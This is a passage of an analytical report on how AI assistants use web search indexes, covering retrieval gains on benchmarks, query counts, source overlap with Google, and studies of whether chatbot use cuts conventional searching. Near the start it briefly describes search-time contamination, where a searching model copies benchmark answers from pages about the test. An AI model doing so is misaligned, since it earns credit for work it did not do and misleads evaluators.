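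| Test | Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.4 | 69.8 | 49.4 |
| BrowseComp | MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 73.0 | 28.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |

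DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered less than half as many questions from memory as MiniMax M2.5 but nearly caught up once it could search. Memory and search were largely interchangeable on these questions. Search improved exam scores less, probably because expert-level problems in mathematics or physics often depend more on reasoning than on finding another document.

Some of the gains may be overstated. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how a model with search can find pages about the benchmark itself, including pages that give the answer. A model that copies the answer from such a page gets credit for research it didn't do.

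Search can also make a model's answers less accurate, which the toy model ignores. LiveBrowseComp gave six models a search tool over a fixed set of documents, with every document that supported the right answer removed. The average score was 26.1% without search and 6.2% with this tool. The models had been able to recall many of the answers, but gave them up after reading irrelevant pages.

Small models have this trouble even with an ordinary search tool. To include it, let $d$ be the share of remembered answers that retrieval spoils. The net gain from retrieval becomes

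$$(1-k)\,r\,i - k\,d$$

where $i$, as before, is the probability that the index contains what the model needs. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports figures for a model with 7 billion parameters. It could answer 18.5% of the questions from memory, and retrieval spoiled 51.2% of those. On the other 81.5%, retrieval produced a right answer only 8% of the time. The result is $0.815 \times 8.0 - 0.185 \times 51.2 = -3.0$ percentage points, so this model would have done better without the index.

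### Does retrieval help better models more?

On easy factual questions, the gain from retrieval can only shrink as models improve, whereas it should grow if models and indexes are complements. GPT-4o already got all the capitals right, so search couldn't improve its score. On the FACTS closed-book questions, perfect retrieval could have added at most 36.8 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and 23.6 to Gemini 3 Pro's. Once a model learns to recall a fact reliably, its maker no longer needs to pay to look it up.

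The exam scores also support this. In the table, the gain from tools falls steadily from 10.8 points to 5.5 as the unaided score rises. This is partly because a better model has fewer mistakes to correct. But tools also fixed a smaller share of those mistakes, about 13% for Mythos 5 compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence, since it covers only four models from two companies, and they may not have used the same tools.

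A controlled experiment gives more mixed results. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters, varying how much text each model trained on and how much it could look up. On most of the tests, retrieval raised the probability that a model gave to the right answer more for small models. But it improved multiple-choice accuracy more for larger models with more training, probably because a passage on the right subject makes all the related answers look more plausible, and only a better model can identify the one the passage supports. Accuracy is the more relevant measure because users care about getting the right answer, and the accuracy results support the view that language models and search are complements.

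In the same experiment, looking up documents that the model had already trained on still gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of looking up new ones. Training on a document is evidently a poor substitute for being able to look it up. A typical model got 91% of the largest gain from a collection with one token for each of its parameters, and making the collection up to 20 times bigger added little. This would make a giant index less valuable if it held generally, but most of the tests were on school science, common sense and general knowledge, and an obscure fact is much more likely to be missing from a small collection.

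The study of small models comes close to testing whether a better index matters more to a better model. It compared ordinary retrieval with perfect retrieval, which always supplied a passage containing the answer. On questions the models could already answer on their own, the 7-billion-parameter model got significantly fewer wrong with perfect retrieval than with ordinary retrieval. For the smaller models, the difference could have been chance. The quality of the index therefore began to matter only with the more capable model. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the ones people use.

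LiveBrowseComp extends the test to large models and multi-step research. Memory contributes almost nothing to its scores and every model used the same search tool, so differences between models mostly reflect how well they search and read. Scores ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4, and models that did well on BrowseComp tended to do well here too. In all three families with an older and a newer version, the newer one gained more from search: DeepSeek went from 37.6% to 38.3%, Kimi from 30.5% to 31.7%, and GLM from 28.5% to 33.9%. The test has only 335 questions, so the first two differences could be luck. Models also still have a lot of room to improve. In the separate test with a fixed library, the models with reported figures used the right evidence less than a third of the time after finding it.

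The gain from retrieval shrinks for well-known facts and seems to grow for recent ones. For difficult questions about older material, whether it grows depends on whether a model's research skill improves faster than its memory. The argument that language models and search engines complement each other therefore holds for the part of the web that models can't store, but not for the material that people look up most often and that changes least, which was also the easiest for an index to supply.

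Another reason for AI companies to want an index is that it lets them use cheaper models. GPT-5 mini scored only 16.0% on the FACTS closed-book questions, but it scored 67.9% on the benchmark's separate search questions, ahead of the 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recalls far more facts. Across all 15 models, closed-book scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4%, and search scores only from 60.0% to 83.8%. The two sets contain different questions, so one score shouldn't be subtracted from the other. Still, a search tool can evidently make up for a model's poor recall, unless the model is too small to use the documents reliably.

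### When a model stands in for the search engine

ZeroSearch, a method that researchers at Alibaba published in 2025, trains a model to search by using a second language model in place of a search engine. This can look like proof that a language model can do a search engine's job. Developers often teach a model to search by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, sends queries as it goes, and receives a reward when it answers correctly. This takes a huge number of searches, and a search company may charge for each one. In ZeroSearch, the second model replies to each query with documents it has made up. Some are helpful and some are deliberately useless, and the useless ones become more common as training goes on. The model being trained learns to write queries and to pick out what it needs from the replies.

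Unlike a search engine, the stand-in is given the correct answer in its instructions, along with the practice question, so it can write a helpful document without having stored the fact. Real users' questions don't come with answers, so the trained model still needs a real search engine to find out anything that neither model has stored.

The method could cost index owners the fees for practice searches, but it also produces models that are better at using an index, which raises $r$. A developer could keep using the stand-in after training and stop paying for searches, but the stand-in's documents would contain only what it had memorized or fabricated, so the user would get a closed-book answer.

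## How does an AI assistant use a search index, and how many searches does it add?

An assistant may run several searches to answer a question, or none. How much assistants use search indexes therefore depends on how often they search and how many queries they send each time. Researchers' estimates of both vary so much that total use of search indexes could rise or fall as people switch to assistants.

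### From a question to a cited answer

According to the trade site PPC Land, Google's example of a question for AI search is "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Given this question, the model first outputs either the start of an answer or a search request, which the software around it carries out. Any large model could answer without searching, because it has trained on plenty of gardening advice.

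Whether an assistant searches depends partly on the instructions the developer puts before each conversation. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, swapped these instructions between OpenAI models and tested each model on the same 1,000 prompts. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched the web on 634 prompts. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, it searched on 478, while GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 with the same instructions. The model's training therefore seems to matter more than the instructions.

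If the model searches, it usually rewrites the question first. In Google's example of what it calls query fan-out, the model writes separate queries about choosing a weedkiller, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing new ones. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT writes short strings of keywords that keep 43% of the question's words. It adds the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user never mentioned to 28%, so stored knowledge can influence an answer before the model has read any search results. Gemini writes fuller questions that stay closer to the original.

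The search engine then looks up each query in its index and returns a list of pages. Amani and colleagues studied chat logs donated by 613 users of four assistants and found that ChatGPT received an average of 14 pages per query. At that rate, three queries about the lawn would return about 42 pages, including duplicates, while a person would rarely look past the first ten.

Next, software re-ranks the pages to choose what the model should read. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that a page's position in ChatGPT's list correlated more with how closely its meaning matched the queries (0.20) than with how closely its words did (0.08). A page about getting rid of dandelions could therefore rank high without containing the word "weed". Both correlations are weak and leave most of the ordering unexplained.

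The software adds text from the chosen pages to the model's input, but the model doesn't necessarily rely on it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, asked GPT-4o to rank brands using snippets from the web, then swapped two of the names wherever they appeared. The rankings of well-known brands moved by an average of 2.6 places and those of obscure ones by 4.6, which suggests that the model relied more on memory for well-known brands. But just reordering the snippets moved the rankings by 2.3 and 4.2 places, so much of the movement may be due to instability rather than the content of the snippets.

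Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches links. In the donated logs, ChatGPT cited about four pages in each answer that involved a search. Across ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in an answer had support only in pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited, so a reader who sees only the cited links could easily underestimate how much of the answer came from the index. At least 15% of claims matched no retrieved page and probably came from the model's memory.

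### Searching in rounds

A research agent is a model that keeps searching and reading until it has enough for a report. Suppose its first round of searches about the lawn shows that the right weedkiller depends on the type of grass. It could then search for products that are safe on fescue, and after reading about those, for how soon the owner can sow new seed. If the agent sends $f_t$ queries in round $t$ and stops after $T$ rounds, it sends

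$$f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_T$$

queries in total.

Ordinary assistants also do this on a smaller scale. In the logs, ChatGPT, Grok and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek sent several queries at once each round, while Claude sent one at a time and took more rounds. Amani and colleagues found that later queries used more words from pages the assistant had already retrieved and were more specific about dates, places and names.

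Many of an agent's queries are repeats. According to *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), agents tend to alternate between rewriting a query heavily and sending an earlier one again. They make small edits of a few words only in the early rounds, and from the third round onwards they repeat queries more often, probably because they are getting stuck. An agent can therefore send many queries to an index during a long research task without searching for much that is new. It is hard to say whether people search more efficiently, because no public records of human search sessions are suitable for the same analysis.

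### How often assistants search

The longest-running figures come from Semrush, which sells search-marketing software and analysed more than a billion lines of American browsing data from October 2024 to February 2026. According to MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*, the share of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled ranged from 15% to 66.3%. It was 46% in late 2024 and 34.5% in February 2026, after falling every month since November. Semrush has an interest in the subject because its customers want to know how to appear in AI answers, but a falling share doesn't obviously help its sales.

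MediaPost and *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* (Goodwin) both give the 34.5% as a share of queries, but Semrush's description of the range refers to sessions. The difference matters because the average session contained 1.75 questions by February. If 34.5% of sessions included a search, but for only one question each, ChatGPT ran a search for only about 20% of questions.

The figure in the donated logs is much lower. ChatGPT searched in 42,273 of 690,754 exchanges, or 6.1%. Grok searched in 5.6%, DeepSeek in 4.8% and Claude in 2.6%. These are averages over the whole period of the logs. Amani and colleagues found that the share was rising on all four, so the recent rate must be higher. Their 310 ChatGPT users may also be unusual. Even so, a steady rise is hard to reconcile with Semrush's falling figures for the winter of 2025–26.

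Assistants also differ greatly in how often they search when given the same questions. On the 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched 14% of the time, DeepSeek-v4-flash 58%, Grok-4.3 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 83%. Claude's extra searches did not clearly help. An AI judge scored answers for accuracy from one to five, and on the prompts Claude had chosen to search for, Claude's answers averaged 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. GPT-5.3-chat, which searched least, improved from 2.81 to 3.50 with search. The judge's scores were within a point of human ratings only 67 to 77% of the time, so a difference as small as Claude's is weak evidence.

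Some searches are unnecessary. GPT-4o could name all the world's capitals from memory, but when Kirsten and colleagues put the same questions to a version of GPT-4o built for search, it searched for 98% of them, and Gemini searched for every one. Developers could cut these searches without making the answers worse. They can also change how often an assistant searches by releasing a new model or rewriting its instructions, so an index owner that sells to assistants could lose much of its demand even if people's questions stay the same.

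In November 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, explains that the company counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer product, made the claim without saying where the Google figure came from, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026). OpenAI has good reason to want to look like a serious rival to Google, because it sells advertising in ChatGPT and may be about to go public.

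Fry counted people's questions, and one question can produce several machine queries. If the average is three, ChatGPT sends 60% as many queries as Google receives. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published a count of machine queries that could confirm this.

### How many queries one question produces

Most estimates for ordinary assistants fall between one and five searches per request. The highest figures come from Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of Search, who has said that AI Mode can send tens, hundreds or even thousands of queries for a single request, according to PPC Land. He was promoting the product and describing what it can do, so it may send far fewer for a typical question.

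Two smaller studies found lower numbers for ChatGPT. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) counted 42 queries from 20 real prompts. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), 85 of the 90 ChatGPT answers that showed their queries listed only one. The paper treats these counts as lower bounds, because most of the sources ChatGPT credited did not appear in the search results it showed.

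| Assistant | Average queries per searched question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.55 | Amani and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | about 4 | *What Drives AI Citations?* |
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | Amani and colleagues |
| Gemini | about 3 | *What Drives AI Citations?* |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | Amani and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | 2.10 | *From Prompt to Recommendation* |
| Claude | 1.80 | Amani and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | at least 1.07 | *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* |

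Amani and colleagues have by far the largest sample of everyday use, with more than 48,000 ChatGPT queries, so three is a reasonable estimate of how many searches ChatGPT runs when it searches to answer a question. A few questions lead to more than ten searches, which raises the average.

### Does AI search need the same index?

Several studies have compared the pages that AI search uses with Google's ordinary results. They usually measure overlap by Jaccard similarity, which for two sets of sources $A$ and $B$ is

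$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten pages have three pages in common, they contain 17 different pages, and their similarity is 3/17, or about 0.18.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found the same average similarity between the sources in AI Overviews and those in the ordinary results beneath them. They sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and compared the sources from ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini for each query that produced all three. Similarity was 0.16 between Gemini and the ordinary results, and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews, even though a version of Gemini writes the overviews. Chance variation explains only part of these differences. Running the same query twice gave a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

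All three lists come from Google, so low overlap alone can't show that AI search uses a different index. Two systems can store the same pages and rank them differently. Grossman and colleagues also found less agreement between Google and Bing (0.14) than between Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews (0.23), using a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list.

Fan-out can't fully explain the low overlap. Assistants search for something other than the question as typed, which could lead them to different pages, but *What Drives AI Citations?* found little overlap even when it ran the assistants' own queries through ordinary search engines. Only 5.6% of the pages Gemini cited were in Google's top ten for those queries, although Gemini uses Google Search. For the pages ChatGPT retrieved, the figure was 0.7% with Google and 0.5% with Bing. The assistants must therefore also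 be selecting pages differently.

Part of the difference is that AI search looks further down the list of results. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites AI Overviews used were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% were missing from the top 100. This did not make the answers broader. Ordinary results covered 78% of the concepts the researchers identified for a query, while the AI systems covered 71% to 78%. The first five ordinary results were usually enough for high coverage. On the queries where the systems disagreed most, many of which were vague or badly worded, ordinary results did better than AI Overviews, 67% to 55%.

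AI search also tends to use newer pages. Chen and colleagues found that for consumer electronics, the median page Claude cited was 62 days old, compared with 130 days for Google's results. For cars, the medians were 148 and 493 days. Many pages had no usable date, including more than half of Google's results on cars, so the exact ages are uncertain. ChatGPT often adds the year to its queries, which may explain part of the pattern for that assistant. A rarely updated index would serve these systems badly.

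FastSearch, a Google system revealed in the antitrust case, may explain how one index can produce such different lists. According to PPC Land, it uses a set of ranking signals called RankEmbed and returns results faster than ordinary Search, but of lower quality. Experiments by the marketing agency DEJAN in 2025 suggested that AI Mode gets its pages from FastSearch. Google has not confirmed this, and outside experiments can show only that the results are similar. Google says AI Mode can use a page only if the page is in its ordinary index and eligible to appear in Search with a snippet.

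Google's AI products therefore seem to use the same stored pages as its search engine but rank them differently. Gemini can also use less of the index, because site owners can block Google from using their pages in Gemini's answers without losing their place in Search. Grossman and colleagues found that 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*, had done so and that Gemini never cited them.

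There is less evidence about which indexes assistants outside Google use. ChatGPT probably relies heavily on Bing as well as on OpenAI's own index, according to 凤凰网's account of reporting by *The Verge*. The account also mentions speculation that some queries go to Google. Assistants also retrieve different sources. In the donated logs, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, while Claude's results contained neither.

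For an index owner, these findings suggest that coverage and freshness matter more to an assistant than a perfectly ordered top ten, because a model can read 40 pages, far more than a person will. Ranking still matters because the search engine has to pick those 40 pages from billions. The order of results can also affect the answer, since GPT-4o changed its brand rankings when Chen and colleagues changed only the order of its snippets. The testimony that Copilot depends heavily on Bing's ranking is further evidence that ranking matters.

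### Adding up the searches

A person can search less while using search indexes more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone makes 35 conventional searches a week, and that this falls to 21 after they start using an assistant. They also ask the assistant 20 questions a week. It uses search to answer 40% of these, or eight questions, and sends three queries for each. That adds 24 machine queries, so the weekly total rises from 35 to 45.

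| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional searches, each with a results page | 35 | 21 |
| Machine queries | 0 | 24 |
| Total retrieval | 35 | 45 |

The person sees two fifths fewer results pages, but total retrieval rises by more than a quarter. In general, if the person asks $N$ questions, the assistant searches for a share $p$ of them and sends $f$ queries each time, and the person gives up $L$ conventional searches, total retrieval breaks even when

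$$N\,p\,f = L$$

With 20 questions and 14 lost searches, an assistant makes up for the lost searches when $p \times f$ is 0.7. If it sends three queries each time it searches, it has to search for just over 23% of questions. If it searches for 40% of questions, it has to send an average of 1.75 queries each time.

Estimates of how often assistants search fall on both sides of that 23%. At Semrush's 34.5%, the assistant would add about 21 queries and total retrieval would rise to 42. If that figure refers to sessions and the true rate is nearer 20% of questions, the assistant would add 12 and the total would fall to 33. At the 6.1% in the donated logs, it would add fewer than four and the total would fall to about 25. The loss of 14 searches is also an assumption. If people don't search less after they start using a chatbot, any query the assistant makes raises the total.

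The gain may also go to a different company. If this person used Google before and the assistant uses Bing, Google loses 14 searches while Microsoft gains 24 queries. Microsoft estimated that Bing had about 3% of the search market in 2023, so machine queries could make a far bigger difference to Bing than to Google.

### Why a machine query may be worth less

An index owner that loses the 14 searches and gains the 24 queries maintains its income only if a machine query brings in at least $14/24$, or 58%, as much as a conventional search. This is hard to achieve because no person sees advertisements beside a machine query, so the assistant's maker has to pay the whole amount.

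The owner also loses the human clicks that help it improve its ranking, and an assistant's behaviour is a poor replacement for them. An assistant may fetch a page only because its software fetches every result. If it then sends a different query, the first results may have been poor, but this is weak evidence because assistants routinely rewrite queries.

Machine queries may also cost more to serve. A search engine can save work by storing the results of common queries and reusing them. But when *What Drives AI Citations?* put the same questions to ChatGPT twice in one day, ChatGPT's two sets of search queries overlapped by only 2.7%. Stored results would help when an agent repeats a query within a task, but not much when thousands of people ask an assistant similar questions.

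Google is better off when the machine queries come from its own AI Mode, because the person is still on a Google page, where Google can see what they click and began introducing shopping advertisements in February 2026. But if AI Mode sends 50 queries to answer one question, revenue from the advertisements beside that answer has to cover the cost of all 50.

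## Do people search less once they use a chatbot?

The weekly calculation in the previous section assumed that someone who starts using an assistant does 14 fewer of their 35 conventional searches. Three research teams have tried to measure the actual change from records of the web pages people load. One reports about a fifth fewer searches, another a brief increase, and the third an increase followed by a large fall. Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are compared by how long people had been using a chatbot.

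### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't can mislead, because the two groups differed before chatbots existed. Students, for example, took up ChatGPT early, and they have a lot to look up. If chatbot users search more than other people, that may be only because busy or curious people like both tools.

Measure Protocol's *Google and ChatGPT Search Insights* (2026) covers nearly 10,000 people who used both ChatGPT and Google between June 2024 and June 2025. It compares people with themselves at different times, which removes the fixed differences between them. They made a median of 189 Google searches a month when they were active on ChatGPT and 152 when they used it less. The pattern was the same for light, moderate and heavy users, and the company concluded that ChatGPT is expanding Google search, not replacing it.

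The company's own example suggests another explanation, that the same task can lead people to use both tools. A woman it calls Maya plans a trip to Japan by asking ChatGPT for ideas and routes, then using Google to book hotels and check flights. She will use both much more in a month when she has a trip to plan than in a month when she doesn't.

The same figures could occur even if Google were losing many searches to ChatGPT. Suppose Maya has 250 things to look up in the month of the trip, and asks ChatGPT about 61 of them and Google about the other 189. In a quiet month she has 155, and asks ChatGPT about 3 and Google about 152. Google loses 61 searches to ChatGPT in the busy month, yet Maya makes 24% more Google searches when she is active on ChatGPT. The two medians are consistent with this kind of loss, but also with ChatGPT prompting people to search more.

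### Comparing people who start at different times

Economists often handle this problem with a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on people adopting something at different dates. Someone who will take up a chatbot in November is a better comparison for someone who took one up in March than a person who never does, because both are the sort of person who eventually adopts. Researchers measure how far the March group's searches have moved since the week before adoption, and subtract the change over the same weeks among people who have not yet adopted. For people who adopted in week $g$, the estimated effect in a later week $t$ is

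$$\left(\bar{Y}^{\text{adopted}}_{t} - \bar{Y}^{\text{adopted}}_{g-1}\right) - \left(\bar{Y}^{\text{not yet}}_{t} - \bar{Y}^{\text{not yet}}_{g-1}\right)$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average number of searches in a week. Suppose the March group goes from 33 searches a week to 30 by August, while the November group goes from 31 to 33. The estimate is $-3 - 2 = -5$, a bigger fall than anyone would see by watching the March group alone.

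The subtraction removes the effect of holidays and anything else that affects both groups equally, but not the effect of other changes in people's lives that coincide with adopting the chatbot. For example, starting a degree may lead someone to take up ChatGPT that week and also to search more. The estimate is right only if the two groups' searches would have moved in parallel had nobody adopted. Researchers can check whether they moved in parallel before adoption, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

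Researchers can use an access expansion, in which a company opens a feature to a whole class of users on one day, to separate the feature's effect from changes in users' needs. The users didn't choose the date, so there is no reason for their needs to change that week in particular. Researchers can follow them before and after the date, alongside a comparison group. However, this measures how a new feature affects people who already use the product, which may be quite different from the effect of first taking up a chatbot.

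All three teams applied one or both of these designs to records from Comscore, which logs the web pages that a large panel of Americans load on their desktop computers.

### A fall that took five months to appear

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tracked searches on Google, Bing and other engines over 52 weeks. Its sample, drawn from a panel of 1.18 million users, was 2,041 households that took up ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard between December 2022 and December 2023. A household counted as adopting in the first of three consecutive weeks in which it used a chatbot at least once. The study left out households that never adopted.

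Before adopting a chatbot, these households made about 33 searches a week. In the week of adoption and the two weeks after it, they made 18.4 more searches a week than expected from the comparison group. Their searching showed no clear change over the next four months. From week 20 to week 47, they made 7.1 fewer searches a week than expected, a fall of 21.7%.

Much of the early jump in searches probably comes from how adoption was defined. A household had to be at its computer three weeks in a row to count as an adopter, whereas a household in the comparison group could have been on holiday. Activity on email, shopping and news sites also seemed to rise by about 23% in those weeks, and a chatbot seems unlikely to make people check their email more. Some jump remained after the researchers adjusted for this activity, but they doubt that the adjustment fully corrected the problem.

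The later fall in searches came five months after people adopted a chatbot. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports the researchers' view that people needed this time to learn which questions a chatbot handled well before they stopped checking its answers on the web. Padilla and colleagues also treat the delay as evidence that the chatbot caused the fall. If a new job, for example, had led someone both to adopt a chatbot and to search differently, their searches should have changed immediately.

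The delay isn't proof, because the school year could also explain part of it. A student who started using ChatGPT for coursework in January would have reached week 20 in June, as classes ended. The school year probably isn't the whole explanation, because weeks 20 to 47 run into the autumn, and leaving out the earliest adopters gave results that weren't statistically different.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. The standard error is 3.5 searches, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 searches a week, which is close to nothing, to a fall of about 14, which is more than 40%.

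Padilla and colleagues then broke the searches down by type. Searches containing a question word such as "how" or "why" fell by a third, from 3.8 a week to about 2.5. Searches that consisted only of a website's name, such as "reddit", showed no statistically significant fall, which the researchers found plausible because the chatbots of the time gave almost no links. However, the estimate for these searches was a 30% drop from only 0.8 a week, and it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. So there is good evidence that people asked search engines fewer questions, but not that they kept using them to reach particular websites. Judge Mehta's finding that people weren't navigating with chatbots is better evidence of the latter.

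The chatbots of 2023 answered almost entirely from stored knowledge, so when a household stopped searching that year, the chatbot didn't query a search index in its place. The index's owner lost both the queries and the people who would have seen the results page.

### More searching in the first twelve weeks

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) concluded that language models can complement search, a more favorable finding for search companies. They followed 4,394 people who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, a window they chose because no major release caused a rush of new users. They defined adoption as Padilla and colleagues did. Searches jumped around the time of adoption and then gradually came down. The number of different websites people visited in a week also jumped, and part of that increase remained when the follow-up ended.

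Gholami and colleagues followed people for twelve weeks. Padilla and colleagues saw no fall in searches before week 20, so the two results are compatible, and people in the later study may well have cut back two months after it ended. The search estimates for weeks 8 to 12 were also so noisy that Gholami and colleagues declined to draw a firm causal conclusion from them.

The teams also used different regressions. The kind that Gholami and colleagues ran can compare people who adopt a chatbot later with people who have already adopted one, which distorts the result if the chatbot's effect grows over time. Padilla and colleagues avoided it for that reason, but they got largely the same answer when they tried it as a check, so the short follow-up is probably the more important difference.

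It isn't clear what explains the extra websites. A chatbot may make it easier to discover new sources, or people may use one when they have a complicated task that would have led them to many websites anyway. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also found that people made about 6.6 more searches in weeks when they visited a chatbot once than in weeks when they didn't. This matches Measure Protocol's finding in a different set of data, but a complicated task like Maya's trip would explain it just as well.

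The researchers also had more detailed records from 308 Chrome users who, starting in May 2025, installed software that saved the full contents of the pages they saw. Of these, 187 used language models, but in only about 8% of their browsing sessions. Sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine included 20.8 websites on average, compared with 17.1 for search alone and about 6 for a chatbot alone. When people switched between the two tools and didn't switch back, 60% of the switches were from the search engine to the chatbot.

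These records show that people use both tools in one sitting, and suggest that they more often finish with the chatbot. They are weaker evidence that the chatbot leads people to explore, because people in longer sessions have more time both to use another tool and to visit more websites. After the researchers adjusted for session length and differences between people, the gap between combined and search-only sessions shrank from 3.7 websites to a little over two.

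### After ChatGPT gained web search

In the 12 November 2026 version of their paper, Shi and colleagues at Bocconi University follow 45,386 households from October 2024 to July 2025. During that period, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Search, which retrieves web pages. Paying subscribers got it on 31 October 2024, free users with an account on 16 December, and people without an account on 5 February 2025.

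Their first analysis closely follows the design of Padilla and colleagues and covers 1,008 households that took up ChatGPT. Conventional searches rose by 8.8 a week in the first four weeks. They were 5.7 a week lower than expected in weeks 4 to 19, and 13.8 lower in weeks 20 to 30, equal to 39% of the 35 searches a week these households had been making. The 95% confidence interval for that last estimate is again wide, from roughly 5 to 23 fewer searches a week.

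Over the 31 weeks, each household made about 35 extra searches early on and about 243 fewer later. The net loss of 208 is 19% of the searches the household would otherwise have made. The average drop over the whole period is therefore much smaller than the drop at the end.

The fall might have come from ChatGPT's new ability to search the web or from people getting used to a chatbot. To distinguish these explanations, Shi and colleagues compared households that adopted ChatGPT before 5 February with those that adopted it on or after that date, and so had web search from the start. In weeks 4 to 19, the later adopters' searches were down by 14.8 a week and the earlier adopters' by only 0.5.

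This is weak evidence that web search has a large effect. The two groups adopted at different times of year, and the later one was observed into the summer. Only 54 of the 642 households in the later group were observed as far as week 19. When the researchers kept only those 54, the gap between the groups over weeks 0 to 19 shrank from 12.8 searches a week to 7.5, and a gap of 7.5 could be due to chance. The researchers also found in a test that the groups' searches were already diverging before adoption. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it is only a hint that web search speeds up the switch.

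### The day ChatGPT Search opened to everyone

Shi and colleagues studied the February expansion, whose timing households did not choose. They compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT, from 18 weeks before the expansion to 25 weeks after it began. ChatGPT use rose by 0.12 sessions a week. They detected no overall change in conventional searches. The estimated change was 0.00 a week, give or take about 3.7, so the data can't rule out a moderate rise or fall.

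The average covers two groups that responded differently. Among households that had made no more than about 18.5 searches a week, searches fell by 3.71, or 36%. Among heavier searchers, the estimate was an increase of 2.9, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the groups was statistically significant.

One explanation is that lighter searchers were looking for different things. Before the expansion, more of their clicks from search engines went to online tools that a chatbot might replace, such as a maths solver, and fewer went to social media. After the expansion, clicks from search engines to tool websites fell by an estimated 46%, and those to consumer brands' websites by 27%. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because another estimation method gave falls of only about 10% for both, and neither was statistically distinguishable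 from zero.

The fall of 3.71 searches also seems too large for the change in ChatGPT use. Lighter searchers added only 0.109 ChatGPT sessions a week, or about one every nine weeks. That is 34 fewer searches for each extra session, far more than one conversation is likely to replace. Web search may have made their existing sessions more useful, which would explain some of the gap. The other estimation method gives a smaller fall, of 2.8 searches. The researchers call these results exploratory as well, because they chose the method and the split between lighter and heavier searchers after trying alternatives. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

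The overall result of zero means that ChatGPT users changed their use of conventional search no more than the comparison group, Gemini users, did. ChatGPT users may still have searched less. If Gemini was also drawing people away from conventional search that spring, subtracting one group's change from the other's would cancel the decline they shared.

The main result in the paper's July version was that wider access to ChatGPT Search cut conventional searches by 9.4%. That figure was widely reported, but it is no longer the paper's result. The researchers had pooled all three expansions and compared 3,882 households that gained access with households that had not used ChatGPT or Claude. Because this compared chatbot users with non-users, any other reason for chatbot users' searches to fall faster would have looked like an effect of the new feature. A narrower comparison in the same version,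 between ChatGPT users with and without accounts in December, showed a fall of only 4.9%. In the November version, the researchers use only the February expansion and compare ChatGPT users with people who were already using another assistant. The 9.4% fall doesn't appear in that comparison.

### How the results fit together

The table shows changes in weekly conventional searches in the three studies of people taking up a chatbot.

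| Study | Adoption period | Adopters | At first | Next few months | From week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues | Dec 2022 to Dec 2023 | 2,041 | +18.4 (weeks 0–2) | No clear change (weeks 3–19) | −7.1 (weeks 20–47) |
| Gholami and colleagues | Aug 2023 to Jan 2024 | 4,394 | Short-lived rise | Gradual decline, imprecise (to week 12) | Not measured |
| Shi and colleagues | Oct 2024 to Jul 2025 | 1,008 | +8.8 (weeks 0–3) | −5.7 (weeks 4–19) | −13.8 (weeks 20–30) |

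The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured searching at different times after adoption. All three found that people searched more at first, and the two that followed people beyond week 20 found that they were searching less by then. On the figures from Padilla and colleagues, the later decline takes about seven weeks to cancel out the extra searches made at the start, so a household's total searches would stay higher than they would have been without the chatbot until about week 27. A study that stopped at week 12 would therefore record an increase even for a household that ended up searching less.

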